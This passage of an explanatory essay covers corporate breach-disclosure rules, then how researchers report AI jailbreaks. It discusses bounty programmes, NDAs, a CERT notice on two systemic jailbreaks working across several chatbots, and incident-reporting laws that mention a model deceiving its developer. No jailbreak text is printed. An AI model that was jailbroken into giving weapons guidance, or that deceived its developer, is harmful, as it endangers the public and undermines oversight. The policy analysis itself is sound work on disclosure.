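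The threat of punishment has weakened. In October 2024 four technology companies paid about $7 million in total to settle SEC charges over how they described cyberattacks. But the SEC's best-known case, against the software company SolarWinds, was dismissed in November 2025, and the agency's enforcement results for that financial year listed no new cases of this kind, according to Vaquill (2026).

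In April 2026 five banking and finance associations asked the SEC to abolish the four-day rule and the annual descriptions. They object that companies have to publish while still fighting off the attacker, and that shareholders may sue over early statements that turn out to be incomplete, according to freewritings.law (2026). The four-day rule was still in force that May. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) describes a November proposal to reduce disclosures about executives' pay rather than breaches.

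### Does attention improve security?

Job advertisements provide the best evidence that press coverage can lead companies to do more than improve their public relations. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared companies before and after their first recorded breach with companies that hadn't had one. In the six months after a breach, a company became 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in any given month, and also 2.1 points more likely to advertise a job in law or public relations.

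On average, companies tried to hire both people to fix the problem and people to manage its consequences. The researchers measured public attention using Google searches and mentions in online news. When a breach caused a sharp rise in attention, companies shifted towards hiring security staff, while hiring in law and public relations rose much less. If publicity mainly produced security theatre, we would expect close to the opposite.

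The study doesn't prove that the attention caused the shift. Heavily covered breaches may also reveal worse security, which would take more specialists to fix. Job advertisements also don't show whether the company hired anyone or became harder to attack. But the increase in advertised security jobs followed hacks and card fraud, not the loss of laptops or paper files, so it seems to be a response to the kind of breach that security staff could prevent.

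Most breaches, however, get very little attention. *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021) examined 45 companies and found that only the largest and most visible breaches lowered its measure of reputation, by 5–9%. The measure rose by 26–29% after an average breach, an odd result that may be due more to how reputation was measured than to what customers thought.

Researchers also disagree about whether breached companies say more about cyber risks in later annual reports. Some found no significant increase, while others found that companies communicated more after an external attack than after an internal breach.

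### When notices become routine

Companies seem to behave better when the law leaves them less discretion. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their own company's shares before revealing an attack if state law clearly required them to report it. Managers tended to trade on what they knew where reporting depended more on their judgement. Some states also limit discretion over timing by setting deadlines of 30 to 60 days for reporting a breach. Penalties matter too if they are large enough. Uber's $148 million settlement was substantial, but a maximum penalty of $10,000 is trivial to a large company.

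The main objection to these laws is that they have produced many notices but little understanding. Fred Cate, a law professor whom Romanosky and colleagues cite, warned in 2005 that people would become desensitised by too many notices. He also thought that a letter did too little to help if breaches really hurt people, and wasted money if they didn't.

Cate's first worry appears to have been justified, since Bana and colleagues report that people tend to do nothing after receiving a notice. Even when a matchmaking website lost data that could embarrass its customers, they used the site less only briefly. A company that expects this reaction has little reason to fear the notice itself.

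Investors have a similar problem with the annual security descriptions that the SEC requires. The financial associations complained in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that companies now use much the same words, partly because they copy each other. The associations want to abolish the requirement, so they have an interest in calling it useless. They also argue that the descriptions help attackers, which is hard to reconcile with calling them generic.

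The laws made companies tell customers about breaches, which publicity alone had not done. Before 2003 a company could lose its customers' data without ever telling them, as ChoicePoint apparently did. But companies mostly disclose what the law specifies, and it requires them to say much less about the causes of a breach than about the breach itself.

The public has learned more from other disclosure rules. Romanosky and colleagues cite research which found that publishing restaurants' hygiene ratings raised inspection scores and reduced foodborne illness, as customers demanded cleaner restaurants. Customers can compare hygiene ratings before choosing a restaurant, but they receive a breach letter after the loss and can't learn from it whether another company would have looked after their data any better.

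## Why is it harder to report an AI bypass than a software flaw?

Someone who finds a security flaw in a large company's software can usually look up a reporting page, send in the details and expect a reply. For a jailbreak, there may be only a feedback button or an email address, or the company may require an NDA before discussing it. Language models make reporting harder, but much of the difficulty comes from the companies' own rules.

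### Where a finder can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run paid programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons, and both require an NDA. They argued that anyone who refused to sign, or whom the companies rejected, had nowhere safe to send such a jailbreak. The companies' pages mostly support this, but "nowhere" is too strong in Anthropic's case.

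Anthropic's public bug bounty covers its code and infrastructure. The May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks but include an email address for reporting them, and Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. In a summary of its voluntary commitments, updated that July, Anthropic gives a different address for jailbreak reports. A researcher outside the paid programme can therefore send Anthropic a jailbreak without signing anything. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, but doesn't say whether this applies to jailbreaks sent by email.

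When OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March, it excluded jailbreaks and invited researchers to apply for private campaigns instead. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology campaign into an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. One of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints is that such programmes open only for a month or two. OpenAI's July change dealt with this a few weeks before their essay came out.

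Participants still have to sign an NDA. In the spring campaign, it covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). A participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a finding couldn't publish the finding or the emails rejecting it.

Google's AI bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that the top reward was for attacks that change a victim's account or data. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers, and received no acknowledgement. They also tried a form for illegal content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Both tools were set up for reporting a single bad answer and had no place to describe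 the jailbreak method.

xAI has a dedicated address for jailbreaks, and in xAI's *Trust & Safety* the company promises to "take every report seriously". Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 and got only the automated reply. xAI may have acted on his report without telling him, and one unanswered email doesn't show how it treats the rest. But he had no way to find out.

Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta still excluded jailbreaks a year later. In 2024, Microsoft didn't normally pay for prompts that produce content only the attacker sees, and most jailbreaks in the news are of this kind.

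### Why bounties leave jailbreaks out

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it sent people reporting model safety problems to a separate form. It said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google gives a more practical reason for using a separate channel in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. It says its feedback tools record the model version and the user's context, which its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

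That is a good reason to want those details, but a reporting page could ask for them too. The feedback tools suit an ordinary user reporting one bad answer, but not a researcher reporting a universal jailbreak, because the engineers need the full method and the researcher needs to know that somebody has read the report.

Jailbreaks are also plentiful. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) cites a "broad recognition" that every model then in use could be jailbroken to some extent. If a company promised to pay for every jailbreak, it might receive thousands of slightly different prompts, many of which only made the chatbot swear. Bounties for jailbreaks are lower as a result. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, from an independent bounty program that covers many companies' models, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its internal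 parameters. The risk of too many reports is a good reason to pay only for serious jailbreaks, but not to leave people without a proper channel for reporting a serious one for free.

Bounty rules also depend on who gets hurt. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes control of someone else's AI assistant, as long as the attack works at least half the time. That attack harms a customer, whereas the victim of a crime planned with a jailbroken chatbot usually has no connection to the company. Companies created bug bounties to protect themselves and their customers, so jailbreaks fit them badly even when the possible harm is much greater.

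OpenAI pays more for software flaws than for AI bypasses. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI had raised its maximum reward for an exceptional security finding to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

### What the NDAs protect

There is a strong safety case for keeping some details secret. If someone posts a weapons jailbreak on social media, it works for everyone who reads the post until the company fixes it, and perhaps for longer on other companies' models. Any accurate instructions it has produced stay dangerous after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and explosives, so the post's readers could include people who would use such weapons.

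Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that an NDA should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but they object that existing NDAs cover much more, including, at Anthropic, jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It's also unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and tell governments and other affected developers.

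Allowing some disclosure seems a better balance than a total ban. If the public learned that a company had taken four months to fix a universal jailbreak, attackers would gain very little, since the UK's AISI has already said that it finds such jailbreaks in every system it tests. But the company's reputation would suffer, and a total ban protects it from that.

The company also decides how serious a finding is. In OpenAI's spring campaign, a single prompt had to get answers to all five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The task is clear, but OpenAI judges the answers and rewards partial successes only at its discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that participants never see the rubric. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that outsiders can't tell which reports OpenAI's public safety bounty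 has accepted, or why.

Experienced testers have similar trouble. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

### Did outside pressure open Anthropic's cyber channel?

Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 requires no NDA and lets researchers warn other affected companies, but it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to pressure from the government's order, not to cybersecurity being more or less dangerous than weapons.

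The timing supports them, since Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's plan for the programme in its story about the end of the export controls. The subject alone can't explain the programme's openness, because the bounty Anthropic announced in August 2024 covered cybersecurity as well as weapons and was by invitation only. OpenAI, which faced no such order, continued to exclude jailbreaks from its public bounty.

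But Anthropic's public bounty for software flaws already had most of the open terms on May 7, a month before Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic didn't invent them under pressure. It told researchers that it supported their right to publish and would never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It then applied much the same terms to cybersecurity jailbreaks, because the people who find them often come from software security and expect such terms.

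The dangers also differ, because a program's owner can fix a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but no software patch can protect people from a nerve agent. Payment may matter too, since a company that pays for a finding tends to want control over it. The government's order probably explains why Anthropic opened the channel that summer, while existing practice in software security explains the channel's terms. News coverage is a weaker explanation because most of it came after the order.

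Even the terms for software flaws give Anthropic a lot of control. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal that a flaw exists until they receive its written confirmation, and it sets itself no deadline for providing that confirmation.

### Why findings end up on social media

A researcher who won't sign an NDA can post the jailbreak online or take it to a reporter. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, most of the reaction on the technology forum Hacker News was critical, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Users complained that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One user was interested in the subject but wrote that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

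The terms made the bounty a poor bet for many people. Only the first person to clear all five questions was guaranteed the $25,000. Someone with a 5% chance, by their own estimate, could expect $1,250 on average and would have to keep quiet whether they won or lost. The reward is now $50,000, which raises that average to $2,500. People can instead post a jailbreak online for free and get credit immediately.

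Publicity can also be the only way to get an answer, as Mindgard found when it took its ChatGPT images to the BBC. This happens with ordinary software too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products, and they blame companies that threaten researchers with legal action or break promises to them. They also cite Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

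Because the NDAs silence specialists but not people with funny screenshots, they probably make news coverage look more trivial than the underlying problem.

### Fear of a written record

If a company does nothing about a report that its model gives usable advice on weapons, and someone later gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can use the report as evidence that the company was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of being sued could deter developers from documenting risks. They suggest that this fear may also be a reason companies leave reports unanswered.

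Their evidence is that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit AI developers' liability for mass harm, and backed away from it after a public outcry. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, as any company would, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report is also a weak legal defence, because the researcher keeps a copy and an automated reply proves that the message arrived.

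The fear probably has more effect on what a company itself writes down. Its engineers might discuss a jailbreak only by phone, or its lawyers might ask them not to estimate how many people had used it. Interviews show that lawyers already discourage written reports after data breaches, but nobody seems to have interviewed lawyers and engineers at AI companies, so how common this is there is unknown. A legal duty to keep records would change the incentive, because failing to keep them would itself be an offence.

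### How far does the comparison with software hold?

A jailbreak fix is less certain to work than a software patch, which matters most when setting disclosure deadlines. A software flaw usually has a patch after 90 days, but a jailbreak may have only a block that a reworded prompt can get around, so publishing the full method can still be dangerous. This is a reason to keep exact prompts confidential for longer than the details of a software flaw, but not to hide that there was a problem.

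Jailbreaks don't normally have CVE numbers, and it's hard to say whether a reworded prompt is a new jailbreak or the same one. It's possible to number techniques, though not every variant. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) gave two related jailbreaks a single number, VU#667211. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other on seven of them, with almost the same wording each time.

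CERT notified most of the companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25, so most had 50 days' notice but X had only 17. CERT could give all the companies the same information under one number, but it couldn't make them answer in public. It wrote that various vendors had made statements and changed their services, yet its list of responses includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected", even though it wrote in its own description that the jailbreak worked on DeepSeek.

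The same jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no code, perhaps because the companies train their models in similar ways. Software flaws can also affect many companies, but usually because their products share a component, as with Log4Shell. Coordination between companies is therefore even more useful for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, and an NDA with a single company is a particularly bad way to handle a jailbreak.

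The two fields also differ in how they rate severity. Anyone can calculate a CVSS score for a software flaw, but outsiders can't see how OpenAI and Anthropic grade weapons jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale is public but covers only cyberattacks. Because discoverability counts towards a jailbreak's score on that scale, two equally powerful jailbreaks can get different ratings if one finder goes public and the other doesn't. That makes sense for measuring immediate risk, but it makes comparing how well two companies' safeguards work harder.

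Publishing a simple jailbreak can do more harm than publishing a software flaw, because a reader can copy the jailbreak, while most people couldn't turn a description of a flaw into an attack. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can protect all its users in a day or two if it has a fix, because customers don't have to install anything. The makers of open-weight models can't do this, so publication is riskier for them.

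Researchers who look for software flaws also have better legal protection than those who test for jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its bug bounty policy, but that policy excludes jailbreaks. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon breaks the usage rules, so the company could close their account. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing or banning them.

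### Safe harbour for testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Companies could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or set up a fair appeals process for those who lost their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. According to the paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In this small example, a company changed its rules because of a specific request from researchers rather than an embarrassing news story.

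Safe harbour removes one reason to stay silent, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, therefore proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a centre that would pass each report to every company the flaw affects.

### A clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar organisation for jailbreaks. It would take reports all year, grade them on a common scale and tell all affected developers and the relevant governments at once. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward from a fund the companies pay into. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its jailbreaks, which could help reporters check companies' promises.

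A clearinghouse would hold an extremely dangerous collection of working jailbreaks, so criminals and foreign governments would want to steal it. Companies that funded the clearinghouse might also expect lenient treatment. And companies could ignore it unless a law required them to cooperate.

The closest thing so far to a shared channel for reporting AI flaws is FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026 by researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon. It sends reports into CERT's existing process, so a finder doesn't have to work out whom to contact at each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage, and it depends on companies choosing to engage. CERT's 2025 notice lists almost no responses, which is a reason to doubt that they all will.

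AI companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic says the Forum announced plans in 2026 to include more outside groups. Sharing information this way could warn several developers quickly, but the public can't see how much the companies share or what they do in response.

### Must companies tell the government?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require large AI developers to report serious incidents. xAI says little about jailbreaks, but it still has to take the California law into account, and it states that its safety framework complies with that law (xAI, 2025).

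| Law | Start of reporting duty | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model files or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Broadly the same as California | 72 hours |
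| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice for the main types of incident |

None of these laws requires a company to report a jailbreak just because it works. The jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI appeared to produce guidance on a chemical weapon, but it wouldn't have to be reported unless somebody used it to do harm. Even then, California sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a jailbroken chatbot helped someone kill one person, its maker might have to tell the EU but probably not California.

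The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It also covered a critical failure of a model's technical controls, if the failure clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. A powerful universal jailbreak could have met that test before anyone got hurt. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the New York law much closer to California's.

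The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering harmless jailbreaks. A company that signs it must update its confidential safety report to regulators if new evidence seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and a universal jailbreak might do that. The code also forbids retaliation against independent evaluators who follow its conditions, and normally limits any delay in publishing their findings to 30 business days. These terms are far more generous than an indefinite NDA, but they apply only to evaluators the company has accepted.

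A duty to report every jailbreak would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases, such as chatbots writing rude poems. A narrower duty could cover only universal jailbreaks on weapons or cyberattacks. If that duty began only when a company confirmed that a jailbreak was serious, the company would have a reason not to confirm it. The SEC's four-day rule similarly lets companies decide whether an attack is material. Starting the deadline when a company receives a credible report would avoid this problem, and would also make it risky to send a researcher only an automated reply.
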